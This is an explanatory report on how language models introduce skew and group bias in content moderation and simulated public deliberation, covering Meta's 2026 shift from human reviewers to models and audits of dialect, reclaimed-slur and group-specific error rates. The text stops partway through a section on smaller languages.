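# Bias and skew when language models moderate content or simulate public deliberation

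## How language models moderate and simulate debate, and where skew enters

A language model is a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and then produces or classifies text in response to instructions. Social media companies use language models for content moderation, which means deciding whether to keep a post up, remove it, add a label or a correcting note, or show it to fewer people. Governments and researchers use them to summarise the public's comments on a policy, draft statements that many people might accept, or play the part of citizens in a simulated discussion.

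When language models moderate or simulate debate, a few outputs stand in for many human judgements. A moderation model's single yes or no replaces thousands of readers' judgements of a post, and one simulated vote or one-page summary replaces the views of a public. Skew is a systematic difference between the weight a view or group has in the input and its weight in the output. It often works against minority views, meaning opinions that few of the people consulted hold, though some of the experiments below show it favouring them.

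### One post through a moderation system

When someone posts a joke about an immigrant group's accent, the platform already has a written policy for judging it, probably a long one. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports policies of 3,014 words at Bluesky, 9,412 at X and 26,298 at Meta. These policies name the forbidden categories, explain why they are forbidden, and list detailed rules and exceptions.

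Software then combines the policy and the post into one input for a model. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) explains that this "policy-as-prompt" method is appealing because a company can change its moderation by editing a sentence, without retraining the model. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tests a version at Meta, which has been replacing human moderators with language models. In this version, the input can also include the account's biography, stated country and recent posts. The model writes out its reasoning and returns a probability that the post breaks the policy. The company sets a threshold, and every post that scores at or above it counts as a violation. ShieldGemma, a moderation model that *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) examines, has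 a threshold of 0.5, so if two jokes score 0.49 and 0.51, only the second is removed.

Depending on its rules and the category, the platform then removes the post, adds a warning label, reduces its reach or sends it to a person. On Bluesky, the joke would probably go to a person, because human moderators assign the labels for rudeness, intolerance and threats, while software applies labels such as nudity and self-harm. The author can appeal the decision, but appeals can only correct mistakes that someone notices and contests. According to Neumann and colleagues, human moderators now mostly review edge cases and appeals, and label examples for training.

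The labels matter as much as the appeals. Liu and colleagues describe how policy makers first label a few hundred examples, then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred more labels a week. The company trains the model on these people's interpretation of the policy and grades it against the same interpretation.

### One public question through a simulated deliberation

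Public deliberation, in which a cross-section of citizens hears evidence and argues, is too expensive to run often. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, found that researchers use language models for four tasks in deliberation: summarising what people said, aggregating opinions into a shared position, representing individuals by predicting their choices, and facilitating discussion. In a full simulation, language models replace the participants altogether.

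Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, ran such a simulation in South Korea. One of their eight questions was whether environmental policy should rely on stronger penalties and enforcement, or first on voluntary efforts by citizens and firms. They used 640 personas, spread evenly over combinations of sex, age, education and region. Each persona described an invented citizen with a life story. A language model answered the question privately as each persona, and 43 percent of the personas chose penalties, compared with 54 percent of real respondents in the national survey.

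Next the researchers put agents (language models with a role to play over several steps) into rooms of six, three on each side. In each of three rounds, every agent, in random order, read the whole transcript and added one turn. After each round the researchers repeated the private question and kept the answers out of the transcript. Between 35 and 50 percent of the agents changed sides.

The organiser can report the final count or ask a model to summarise the arguments. Lazar and Manuali point out that summarising involves selecting and grouping views, and that in the extreme case it becomes a decision procedure that turns many inputs into one.

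### Measuring a moderator's mistakes

The table uses invented numbers for 10,000 posts. It includes few rule-breaking posts because they are rare in practice. For example, Majumdar and colleagues judged 2.7 percent of randomly sampled Bluesky posts unsafe.

| | Breaks the rules | Permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as harmful | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Left alone | 100 | 9,500 | 9,600 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

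Precision is the share of marked posts that break the rules (200 of 400, or 50 percent). Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the moderator marks (200 of 300, or 67 percent). A false positive is a permitted post that the moderator marks, and the false positive rate is the share of permitted posts that it marks (200 of 9,700, or about 2 percent). The detection rate is the share of all posts that the moderator marks, rightly or wrongly (400 of 10,000, or 4 percent). *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2025) tracks the detection rate alongside accuracy.

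A company could truthfully advertise the 2 percent even if half of its removals were mistakes. Raising the threshold usually improves precision but lowers recall. On random Bluesky posts, Majumdar and colleagues found that the network's own system had perfect precision but only 12 percent recall, while Google's Gemini 3.5 had 55 percent precision and 67 percent recall. The sample of 1,000 posts included only about 27 unsafe ones, so the recall figures are based on few cases.

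Calculating precision, recall and the false positive rate also requires a right answer for each post. In that study, two of the researchers chose the answers and a third settled their disagreements. The joke about an accent may not have a right answer.

### Four places where skew enters

Skew can enter through a model's training, its instructions or persona, the step that combines many judgements into one, and the interaction between agents.

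A language model first learns from a huge body of text, and then in post-training its developers reward the answers they prefer. In a standard form of post-training, the tuned model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to its earlier probability times exp(β × reward), where a larger β lets the tuning move the model further from its starting point. Suppose the untuned model gives answers A and B equally often, and 70 percent of people prefer A, which corresponds to a reward gap of ln(70/30), about 0.85. The tuned model then gives A 70 percent of the time at β = 1, 84 percent at β = 2, and almost 99 percent at β = 5. The formula also implies that an answer the untuned model never gives stays at zero probability however many people prefer it, which *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) treats as an extreme case.

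Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested a related danger by tuning three models towards one side of cultural questions, such as individualism against collectivism. The favoured side soon dominated the models' ordinary answers. With more training, the models also failed to argue the other side when told to, mostly because they could no longer recognise which answer belonged to it. Developers of real products mix many training aims, so the study isolates a mechanism but does not show how large the effect is in deployed systems. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, compared three models before and after post-training on real survey questions. When the tuned versions answered as members of different groups, they exaggerated the differences between the groups about twofold, yet they were generally better at stating directly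 what percentage of people would give each answer.

Instructions change the output even when the model and the posts stay the same. Majumdar and colleagues found that models flagged roughly half as many posts when given the detailed rules as when given only the names and definitions of the categories. Even with a neutral prompt, three models that chose posts for users in *Polarization by Default* (2026) favoured the more polarised ones, almost as strongly as when prompted for controversy. A platform controls only some of the instructions. Neumann and colleagues note that the model developer's hidden instructions take priority over the platform's.

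Personas are also instructions, and the amount of detail in them can change a model's answers. On one of the climate questions that Jang and colleagues asked, 100 percent of the model's answers were for the first option when it had no persona. The share fell to 76 percent when the prompt gave a persona's sex, age, education and region, and to 12 percent when it gave the full life story. Among real Koreans, 51 percent chose that option.

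Skew is easiest to see in the combining step. Suppose 30 of every 100 readers find the earlier joke harmful. A company that trains its moderator on the majority label records "not harmful", and the model gives that answer every time such a joke appears, so a 70/30 split among readers becomes 100/0 in the output.

Majority voting and the threshold both contribute to this. Companies and researchers seldom ask 100 people about a post, and often ask three. If three readers are drawn at random from this public, at least two will call the joke harmful only about 22 times in 100, so the vote already underrepresents the 30% who find it harmful. A model that has learned these odds perfectly then scores the joke at 0.22, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so it never flags the joke. Recording the full split would raise the score to 0.30 without changing any decision.

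Labellers often disagree about how to classify a post. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 posts that crowdworkers sorted into hate speech, offensive and normal. Three people labelled each post, and they disagreed on 48.7 percent of the training posts. A small language model trained on the majority labels was 69 percent accurate overall, but its accuracy was 80 percent on undisputed posts and 58 percent on disputed ones. Training on the split votes barely changed these figures. Some of the disagreement may be carelessness, though people who chose different labels often highlighted the same words as their reason. Decisions also depend on who votes. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of labelling practice, cites a case in which changing the make-up of the jury altered 14 percent of decisions about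 toxic content.

Models that reason at length do not necessarily predict disagreement between people better. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict what share of people would choose each label. On items that split people sharply, DeepSeek's early 2025 models, which were trained to reason on problems with a single correct answer, beat conventionally tuned models in only 18 percent of comparisons.

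Summaries can omit some views entirely and give others too much space. For example, comments on a new bus lane might fall into four themes that account for 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent of the total. If the summary has room for only the three largest, readers can't tell from it that the fourth existed. If those three each get a paragraph of equal length, the 15 percent theme fills a third of the summary, more than twice its share of the comments.

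In a simulated debate, the agents also affect one another, because when one changes position, the next reads the change in the transcript. These shifts need not favour the majority. In one population in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026), only a tenth of the agents began with a positive opinion. "Agree" became the most common position when agents met only members of the opposite camp, but the original majority held when they met only their own camp.

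However, agents' positions can drift during a debate without the agents persuading each other. Jang and colleagues reran their debates with each agent seeing only its own earlier turns, and in five of six models the groups' final positions were nearly the same as in the original debates. Much of the apparent deliberation came from the model answering the same question again after writing about it.

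### Three things people call bias

Bias can mean unequal error rates. Suppose that 1,000 of the 9,700 permitted posts in the table are in a minority dialect, and that these posts receive 110 of the 200 wrongful flags. The false positive rate is then 11 percent for speakers of the dialect and 1 percent for everyone else, while the company still reports 2 percent overall. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (2025), a report from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), finds that errors in both directions fall hardest on marginalised groups, because models silence their legitimate speech and let through abuse aimed at them. Since most platforms adapt one of a few underlying models, the same fault can appear on many of them at once.

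Bias can also mean unequal coverage, where some views never reach the output. Neither error rates nor the politeness of a transcript will reveal this. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reviewed 1,980 simulated discussions among five agents on topics from real citizens' assemblies. The discussions scored about as well as human deliberation for respect and justification, but the agents' starting views were only about a third as diverse as those of the human participants.

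The third meaning is a lean towards one political side. Civelli and colleagues gave models politically extreme personas and found that overall accuracy on hate speech barely changed, going from 78.0 to 78.3 percent for Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. On 688 hateful posts about political groups, this model caught 61 percent of the attacks on left-wingers with left-wing personas and 41 percent with right-wing personas. For attacks on right-wingers, the figures were 63 and 76 percent. The personas were deliberately extreme, so these gaps show how far a persona can push a model, not how far an ordinary moderator leans. An average can hide a lean completely, because a moderator that flags 20 posts too few about one party and 20 too many about the other has the same overall detection rate as an even-handed one.

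### When exact shares are the wrong goal

Only some outputs should mirror the proportions of their input. If a tenth of readers see nothing wrong with a threat of violence, a platform has no reason to leave up one threat in ten. If 5 percent of commenters believe something false about a vaccine, a summary of opinion can report that belief, but a note on the facts need not give it any weight. Dierking and colleagues make this distinction in their proposed remedy, in which a developer sets a target mix of perspectives only for questions on which several perspectives ought to appear.

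The joke about an accent is harder to moderate. Removing 30 percent of such jokes at random would match the split among readers, but it would treat identical posts differently. Muhumuza and colleagues suggest sending disputed posts to a human reviewer, which keeps the disagreement visible, though each post still gets a single decision.

In summaries, strict proportion can exclude more minority views than the crude rule it replaces. Allocating the bus-lane summary's three places in proportion to the comments would give two to the largest theme, one to the second, and none to the 15 percent and 5 percent themes. If the 5 percent are wheelchair users reporting that they can no longer reach the stop, their comment may be the most useful one the council receives.

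## Meta's replacement of human moderators with language models

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, spent 2026 moving content moderation work from people to language models. The company reports that the models make fewer mistakes than its human reviewers. Some employees say the models miss nuance and take down legitimate posts, especially in languages other than English. Both accounts could be true, because Meta's figures are averages and the employees are describing particular kinds of post.

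### The work people still did in 2025

Software was already making most removals before Meta began using language models. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes speed limits that stop bots, matching tools that recognise copies of known violations, and older AI models that estimate how likely a post is to break a given rule. Facebook removed 23.8 million posts in the European Union in the first half of 2025, not counting advertisements and Marketplace listings. Software made 81 percent of those removals, but its share varied greatly from rule to rule.

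| Rule | Posts removed | Share removed by software |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% |

Human reviewers made most of the decisions about bullying and threats, where the same words can be an attack or a joke between friends. Replacing these reviewers therefore changes how Meta moderates arguments and insults much more than how it moderates spam.

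### From the first tests to the layoffs

Meta disclosed in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), published on 11 December, that it had been testing much more advanced models. The one result it reported was that large language models were better than both its existing software and its human reviewers at detecting accounts that impersonate celebrities, a common trick among scammers. Meta said it would switch to the new models over the next few years.

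The rollout began on 19 March 2026. In a newsroom post, Meta (2026) promised to deploy each system only once it consistently outperformed the current methods, and to rely less on the outside firms that supply reviewers. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of these firms and confirms that the new tools run on large language models. According to RTÉ's *Meta says AI rollout will reduce reliance on external vendors*, Reuters had reported a week earlier that Meta planned to lay off at least 20 percent of its workforce, and a spokesperson in Ireland called this speculative.

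On 20 May Meta laid off 10 percent of its employees. *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Meta cut about 8,000 jobs and reshuffled another 7,000 employees. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), a Reuters investigation, found that executives had planned a second round for November, but that Meta dropped those plans around the time of the first. The cuts covered the whole company, and reviewers at outside firms are not Meta employees, so the 10 percent figure does not show how many moderators left.

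According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, the Financial Times reported in June that language models had taken over about half of the review requests that used to go to people, and that Meta wanted to pass 90 percent for some types of content by the end of the year. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, applies the target to content review in general, but heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) also limits it to certain types. These figures are shares of review tasks, so they do not mean that 90 percent of the staff will go. Layoffs had nonetheless begun, mainly among contractors. The Financial Times expected the change to save Meta billions a year, while Meta gave quality as its reason.

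Elton (2026), in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, reports that TikTok announced similar cuts in August 2025, with plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. TikTok says that automation already does nearly all of the work, accounting for over 97 percent of the more than 188 million videos it removed in the second quarter of 2026. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, says that people catch what the software misses. The 97 percent figure doesn't address her point, because it covers only the videos that TikTok removed and not the harmful ones that it missed. Even among the removed videos, as many as 5.6 million were not removed automatically that quarter.

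### Which decisions Meta gives to models

In its March post, Meta assigned the models repetitive review of graphic content, which is the work that harms reviewers most. It also assigned them any area where offenders keep changing their tactics, such as drug sales and scams.

Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that human experts will still write its policies, train and evaluate the models, and make "the most complex, high-impact decisions", such as final rulings on appeals against the loss of an account and reports to the police.

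Many posts fall between these categories. A joke about an immigrant group's accent is neither a scam nor a matter for the police, and the author would not lose their account over it. Meta says that users can still appeal when it removes a single post, but the only appeals on its list of human tasks are those over disabled accounts. If models are to handle more than 90 percent of reviews for some types of content, many decisions about ordinary speech could go to them by default.

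### How Meta obtained its figures

Before a model makes real decisions, Meta compares its judgements with those of the company's most experienced reviewers. For its older tools, Meta described a trial in which the software logged the decisions it would have made on current posts, without acting on them, and reviewers checked those decisions. The new models may go through a similar trial. Meta has not published the sample sizes or the results by language.

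Meta reported in March that, in early tests, the models caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams and cut the rate of mistakes by more than 60 percent. The effect on users depends on how a mistake is defined. Suppose that reviewers remove 100 posts, 80 rightly and 20 wrongly, and that a model reviewing the same material catches 160 real violations. If the rate of mistakes is the share of removals that are wrong, a 60 percent cut lowers it from 20 to 8 percent, and the model wrongly removes about 14 posts. If it is the share of permitted posts that are removed, the number of wrongful removals falls from 20 to 8.

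Meta's moderation of sexual solicitation also had plenty of room for improvement. In the European figures for early 2025, Facebook restored 58 posts for every 100 appeals over sexual solicitation and sexually explicit language, compared with 12 for every 100 over hateful conduct. Some of those restorations came from appeals made in earlier months, and people do not appeal at random, but the gap is wide. A large gain from such a weak starting point helps people whose posts Meta was wrongly removing, but it is poor evidence about the moderation of hate speech.

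The broader figures are more modest: Meta said in November that its newer systems make, on average, 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans "when enforcing against violating content" and find 10 percent more violations. The company described these as results from its latest tests, but The Decoder's summary of the June report contains the same two numbers. Meta may have changed the underlying model between June and November, since the Financial Times reported in June that the company had recently told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark. Meta did not say which model produced the percentages, and a result for one model may not hold for another, even with the same policy text.

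The test is also partly circular, as in the system Liu and colleagues described. Meta trains the models on past decisions by human reviewers and then grades them against other reviewers. If both groups misread an expression common in some community, the models learn the misreading and their matching answers count as correct.

Meta also publishes its enforcement precision, the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people relabel a sample of removed content, sometimes in pairs, with a third person to break ties. In the third quarter of 2025, precision was more than 90 percent on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram. By the end of June 2026, it averaged around 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). So wrongful removals did not surge worldwide as language models replaced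 moderators, and on Instagram they probably became a smaller share of removals. But the figure combines decisions by people, older software and language models, so it does not show the effect of the language models alone, and it excludes violations that Meta missed.

Meta estimates prevalence, or how common rule-breaking content is on its platforms. It credits language models with reducing the prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11 percent at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08 percent in the second quarter of 2026. But Meta had announced in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), published in March, that its next reports would also use AI to measure prevalence. Meta may therefore have changed its moderation and its measurement at about the same time. If the models used for both miss the same content, the prevalence estimate will not include it.

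### What employees describe

On 25 November 2026 the Guardian published interviews with Meta employees. Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, summarises their complaints. They say the models have trouble with nuance, particularly outside English, and often take down posts that should stay up, and that users find it harder than before to get mistakes corrected. One employee said that even people who know someone at Meta struggle to reach anyone who can help, especially in subtle cases.

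The employees described the remaining groups as "skeleton teams", but accounts of their size differ. Dupré writes that some teams kept two-thirds or half of their staff, while *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that layoffs cut some groups by half or two-thirds. A team of 30 would have 20 or 15 people left by Dupré's account, and 15 or 10 by the other. One insider repeatedly tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed.

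These accounts are anonymous, come from people whose colleagues have lost their jobs, and contain no error rates. They are still useful evidence about things that Meta's tests of model error do not cover, such as how long a wrongly banned user waits for an answer and whether anyone is left who knows the local slang. In June, before the Guardian's article, an insider had told the Financial Times that the models were removing harmless content or quietly reducing its reach, and that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout.

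Late in 2025, a bug more than doubled Meta's false positives for what the company called a very brief period. Meta has not linked the bug to language models, but it shows how a fault in one system that makes decisions for billions of posts can quickly cause more errors than any single reviewer could.

The Guardian also reported that Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. This is weak evidence that the models caused the increase, because the count depends on how many people report their cases to the group and does not separate decisions made by models from those made by people. The count is also a tiny fraction of all takedowns. Facebook closed about 109 million accounts in the European Union alone in the first half of 2025, nearly all of them under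 its account integrity rules.

Meta rejected the criticism, saying that the same rules apply to everyone, that claims of political bias are baseless, and that users can appeal. But the same rules can produce different error rates, because a model can apply a rule accurately in English and badly in Amharic. An appeal also helps only if someone with the time and knowledge to judge the case reviews it. In the first half of 2025, people in the European Union appealed 2.25 million Facebook post removals, and Facebook restored about 786,000 posts. Comparing these figures with those for 2026 would help show whether appeals have become harder to win.

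### Why an average cannot settle the question

Suppose a platform reviews a million posts, 95 percent in one language and 5 percent in another. Human reviewers make mistakes on 5 percent of the posts in each language. The platform then brings in a model that makes somewhat fewer mistakes than they do in the more common language and many more in the less common one. All the numbers here are invented.

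| | Posts | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger language | 950,000 | 47,500 (5%) | 38,475 (4.05%) |
| Smaller language | 50,000 | 2,500 (5%) | 5,000 (10%) |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 50,000 (5%) | 43,475 (4.35%) |

The total number of mistakes falls by 13 percent, matching Meta's figure, but speakers of the smaller language see twice as many as before. A model that erred on about 4.35 percent of posts in both languages would produce nearly the same total, so someone who knows only the average cannot tell the two models apart.

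An average can hide larger changes in smaller groups. If the smaller of two languages has 5 percent of the posts, an improvement of 0.1 percentage points in the larger one cancels out a decline of 1.9 points in the smaller, or 9.9 points if the smaller has only 1 percent of the posts. Meta says that its new systems work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, whereas its earlier ones covered about 80 languages. Covering a language means only that the system can process it, but even a mediocre model might be an improvement for a language that Meta used to neglect.

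Meta's average could also hide differences between types of content. Spam made up 46 percent of the posts that Facebook removed in the European Union, and hateful conduct made up 4 percent. If the average weights each removal equally, spam counts about twelve times as much as hateful conduct, and better spam filtering could improve the average even if moderation of political insults got worse.

### What Meta would have to publish

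Meta can already break down its figures by language, as it did in its European report for early 2025, which listed the share of automated removals on Facebook that the company later reversed. The rate was 5.9 percent for Slovenian, 10.7 percent for English, 18.5 percent for German, 23.1 percent for Italian and 24.7 percent for Maltese. The overall rate was 4.1 percent, lower than for any single language, because it covered a different range of content and included Instagram.

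These figures predate the 2026 rollout, and they do not show that small languages always fare worse, since Italian and Spanish have high rates and Estonian and Slovenian low ones. Meta warns that not every reversal corrects an error and that some errors are never reversed. A low rate could mean accurate moderation, or it could mean that few people appeal. To decide between the company's account and its employees', Meta would need to publish:

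- error rates for models and for people on the same posts, in each language and, where possible, each major dialect
- wrongful removals and missed violations as separate figures, since a model can reduce one by increasing the other
- results for each rule, with hateful conduct, bullying and threats kept apart from spam and scams
- results for political posts and for posts about contested events, which are the cases that the employees and outside monitors worry about
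- the number of appeals in each language, how long they took, how many succeeded, and whether a person or a model decided them
- who chose the right answers, and how often those people disagreed
- the number of posts behind each figure, the dates of the test and the model tested

In March, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues asked for part of this in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, writing on behalf of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions.

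Meta could compare the error rates of its reviewers and its model in each language without an enormous study. With 100 posts per language, an error rate of 5 percent is hard to tell from one of 10 percent, because chance can move each result by several points. With 500 posts for the reviewers and 500 for the model, that five-point gap would be about three times its standard error. If both judged the same 500 posts, Meta would need 50,000 posts to cover 100 languages, along with people who know each language well enough to check them.

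## Which posts language models wrongly flag: dialect, identity and political role

A slur can be abusive or affectionate depending on who uses it. Moderation software has long confused the two, so some groups have had far more posts wrongly removed than others. Language models repeat some of these mistakes and avoid others. A company can also introduce new mistakes by giving a model a role, such as a political persona.

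### What older systems got wrong

The best-known finding concerns African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that features of the dialect correlated with the toxic label in collections of tweets labelled by people. Classifiers trained on those labels learned the correlation. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts that they were up to twice as likely to call a tweet offensive if it was in the dialect. When the researchers told labellers which dialect a tweet was probably in, the labellers marked fewer tweets as offensive, so part of the bias came from people misreading unfamiliar speech.

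Other research from 2019 found the same bias in classifiers trained on five different datasets. In 2022 Sap and colleagues reported that labellers who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language that way. However, the twofold figure describes small classifiers trained on tweets, and a language model that follows a written policy may behave differently.

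Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked internal company documents. According to MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), one of them reported that moderators flagged inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content 77 percent of the time. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, describe what appears to be the same statistic but attribute the errors to Facebook's algorithms.

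The 77 percent figure is also ambiguous. It probably means that 77 of every 100 posts Facebook flagged as terrorist content were inoffensive, a precision of 23 percent. It could also mean that Facebook flagged 77 of every 100 inoffensive posts, but that would have made the site almost unusable in Arabic. MPR News reports that the filters produced many false positives and that the moderators, most of them Moroccan, struggled with some 30 dialects and at times relied on Google Translate. Facebook's human review in Arabic was therefore a low standard for a language model to beat.

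### How words come to stand in for intent

An older classifier learns which words tend to accompany the label "abusive". It can wrongly flag harmless posts that name a group, because posts naming that group are abusive far more often in the training collections than on the platform. Suppose 600 of every 1,000 posts containing the word "gay" in a collection are abusive, because the collectors went looking for abuse, but only 20 in 1,000 are abusive on the platform. The classifier still treats the word as strong evidence of abuse, and a post such as "my gay neighbours are moving out" contains little that would lower its score.

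Commercial services still worked partly in this way in 2024. That year, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five of them for *Lost in Moderation* (2025) and found that they often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. In one test, Google's service marked 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people as toxic. Only 200 were toxic, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless texts. Because they relied on particular words, the services also missed much of the hate that contained no slur or group name.

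The share of harmless posts wrongly flagged varied widely by service. On long public comments, it was 3.3 percent for Perspective, a scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, 17.1 percent for OpenAI's service and 58.4 percent for Google's other service. On the short posts of HateXplain, even the best of the five services, OpenAI's, wrongly flagged 41.1 percent. Labellers often disagreed about HateXplain's posts, so one of the three labellers may also have found some of these wrongly flagged posts hateful.

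Language models can use the rest of the sentence to avoid many of the crudest mistakes. But sometimes the meaning of a post depends on who wrote it, and the text does not contain that information.

### Reclaimed slurs

A group reclaims a slur when its members use the word among themselves to express closeness or pride. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, by Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), had 21 people from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities annotate 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word (a slur for gay men) and the b-word (an insult for women). *Policy Over Purpose* tested Perspective and eight language models on the same posts. Four of the language models were built for moderation and four for general use, and most date from around 2024.

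According to the majority of annotators, about 59 percent of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed way, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right about 59 percent of the time. Only two models were more accurate than that, OpenAI's GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model, both after the researchers added definitions to the prompt. WildGuard, a moderation model from the research institute AllenAI, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. Its developers built it to screen chatbot requests, so this was a harsh test, but platforms increasingly reuse such models for purposes their developers did not plan.

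The audit measures agreement with the annotators by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two moderators who each flag 30 percent of posts at random will agree on 58 percent of them. If they actually agree on 79 percent, kappa is (0.79 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. Across all three slurs, the models' kappas ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. They were highest for the b-word, which people of every background use casually. For the n-word, nearly all were negative, and the highest was 0.04.

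The models' explanations of their decisions showed the same gap. They described reclaimed uses of the f-word with terms such as "LGBTQ", but for the n-word they referred to "communities" and "empowerment" without naming Black people. Llama Guard 3, Meta's moderation model, gives a hazard category instead of an explanation. When it flagged a post, the category was almost always "hate", whether the slur was used in a reclaimed or derogatory way.

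Part of the disagreement comes from the design of the test. The annotators were asked to suppose that the author belonged to the group, but the models' basic prompt did not include this instruction. A longer prompt included it and also defined reclaimed and derogatory use. With the longer prompt, GPT-4o, OpenAI's moderation model and Google's Gemma 2 moved closer to the annotators, while Llama 3 and another general model, WildChat, moved further away.

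Google's ShieldGemma gained the most from a change in policy wording. Adding a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation raised its F1 score for recognising reclaimed posts from 0.45 to 0.64. (F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.) The statement lowered the model's estimated probability of a violation by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. A platform that made this change would restore some legitimate posts and let through more derogatory ones.

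The annotators hardly agreed with one another either. Chance and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word. No model can agree closely with most members of a group who disagree among themselves, so the low kappas partly reflect the difficulty of the question. That difficulty does not account for WildGuard's result, because WildGuard gave the same answer to every reclaimed post.

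Most of the language models still did better than Perspective, an older service that scored near the bottom of the audit. Chance and colleagues found that, except for the b-word, Perspective's scores fitted the annotators' judgements better when the annotators imagined that an outsider had written the post than when they imagined that a member of the group had.

### The same sentence about different groups

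Comparing error rates between groups can mislead if the posts about one group are harder to judge. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, avoided this problem by using HateCheck, a set of short test sentences with known answers. It includes 421 templates, each repeated for seven groups with only the group's name changed. For each template, they compared a model's error on one group with its average error on the other six. In September 2026, they tested four models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

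For all four models, the average of accuracy on hateful sentences and accuracy on harmless ones was about 95 to 97 percent. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4 percent of harmless posts about Black people, against at most 3.6 percent for any other group. Eight of the 13 mistakes involved reclaimed slurs, which the test includes only for some groups. On identical sentences, the gap shrank to 3.6 percentage points, and the true gap could be close to zero.

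So these models seldom flag a neutral mention of a minority, whereas the commercial services of 2024 often did. The improvement may be smaller on real posts, because HateCheck's sentences are short and clear and could be in the models' training data, having been public since 2021.

Some wrongful flags remained for every group. MiniMax misjudged 27 of 173 sentences that quoted hate speech in order to object to it. In its explanations, it often noted that the words were quoted but still counted them as an offence. On a platform, this mistake would affect people who report or criticise abuse. All four models also misjudged the same 26 sentences, 24 of which were insults such as "You are human garbage" or attacks on targets that HateCheck does not treat as protected. HateCheck classifies these as not hateful, but a platform that bans personal abuse would want to remove many of them.

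The models' unequal treatment of groups was clearest in the hateful statements they missed. Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, or about 27 extra misses in 325 statements. DeepSeek's difference was 4.4 points. Hy4's explanation described "I really can't stand women like you" as dislike of an individual, but the model labeled the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. It made this kind of distinction in 22 of the 30 templates where it missed an attack on women.

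Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not clearly help. Hy4's gap for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points, which could be due to chance. The definition does not mention immigration status, and with it Hy4 missed more attacks on immigrants, widening its gap for them from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Wang and Song note that in 2021 smaller classifiers missed attacks on women about twice as often as other attacks, so newer models have reduced this problem but not eliminated it.

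### Ordinary posts and smaller languages

Hate speech is much rarer on a real platform than in a test set such as HateCheck. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers annotate 540,000 tweets in eight languages, all from one day in September 2022. On average, 0.29 percent were hateful.

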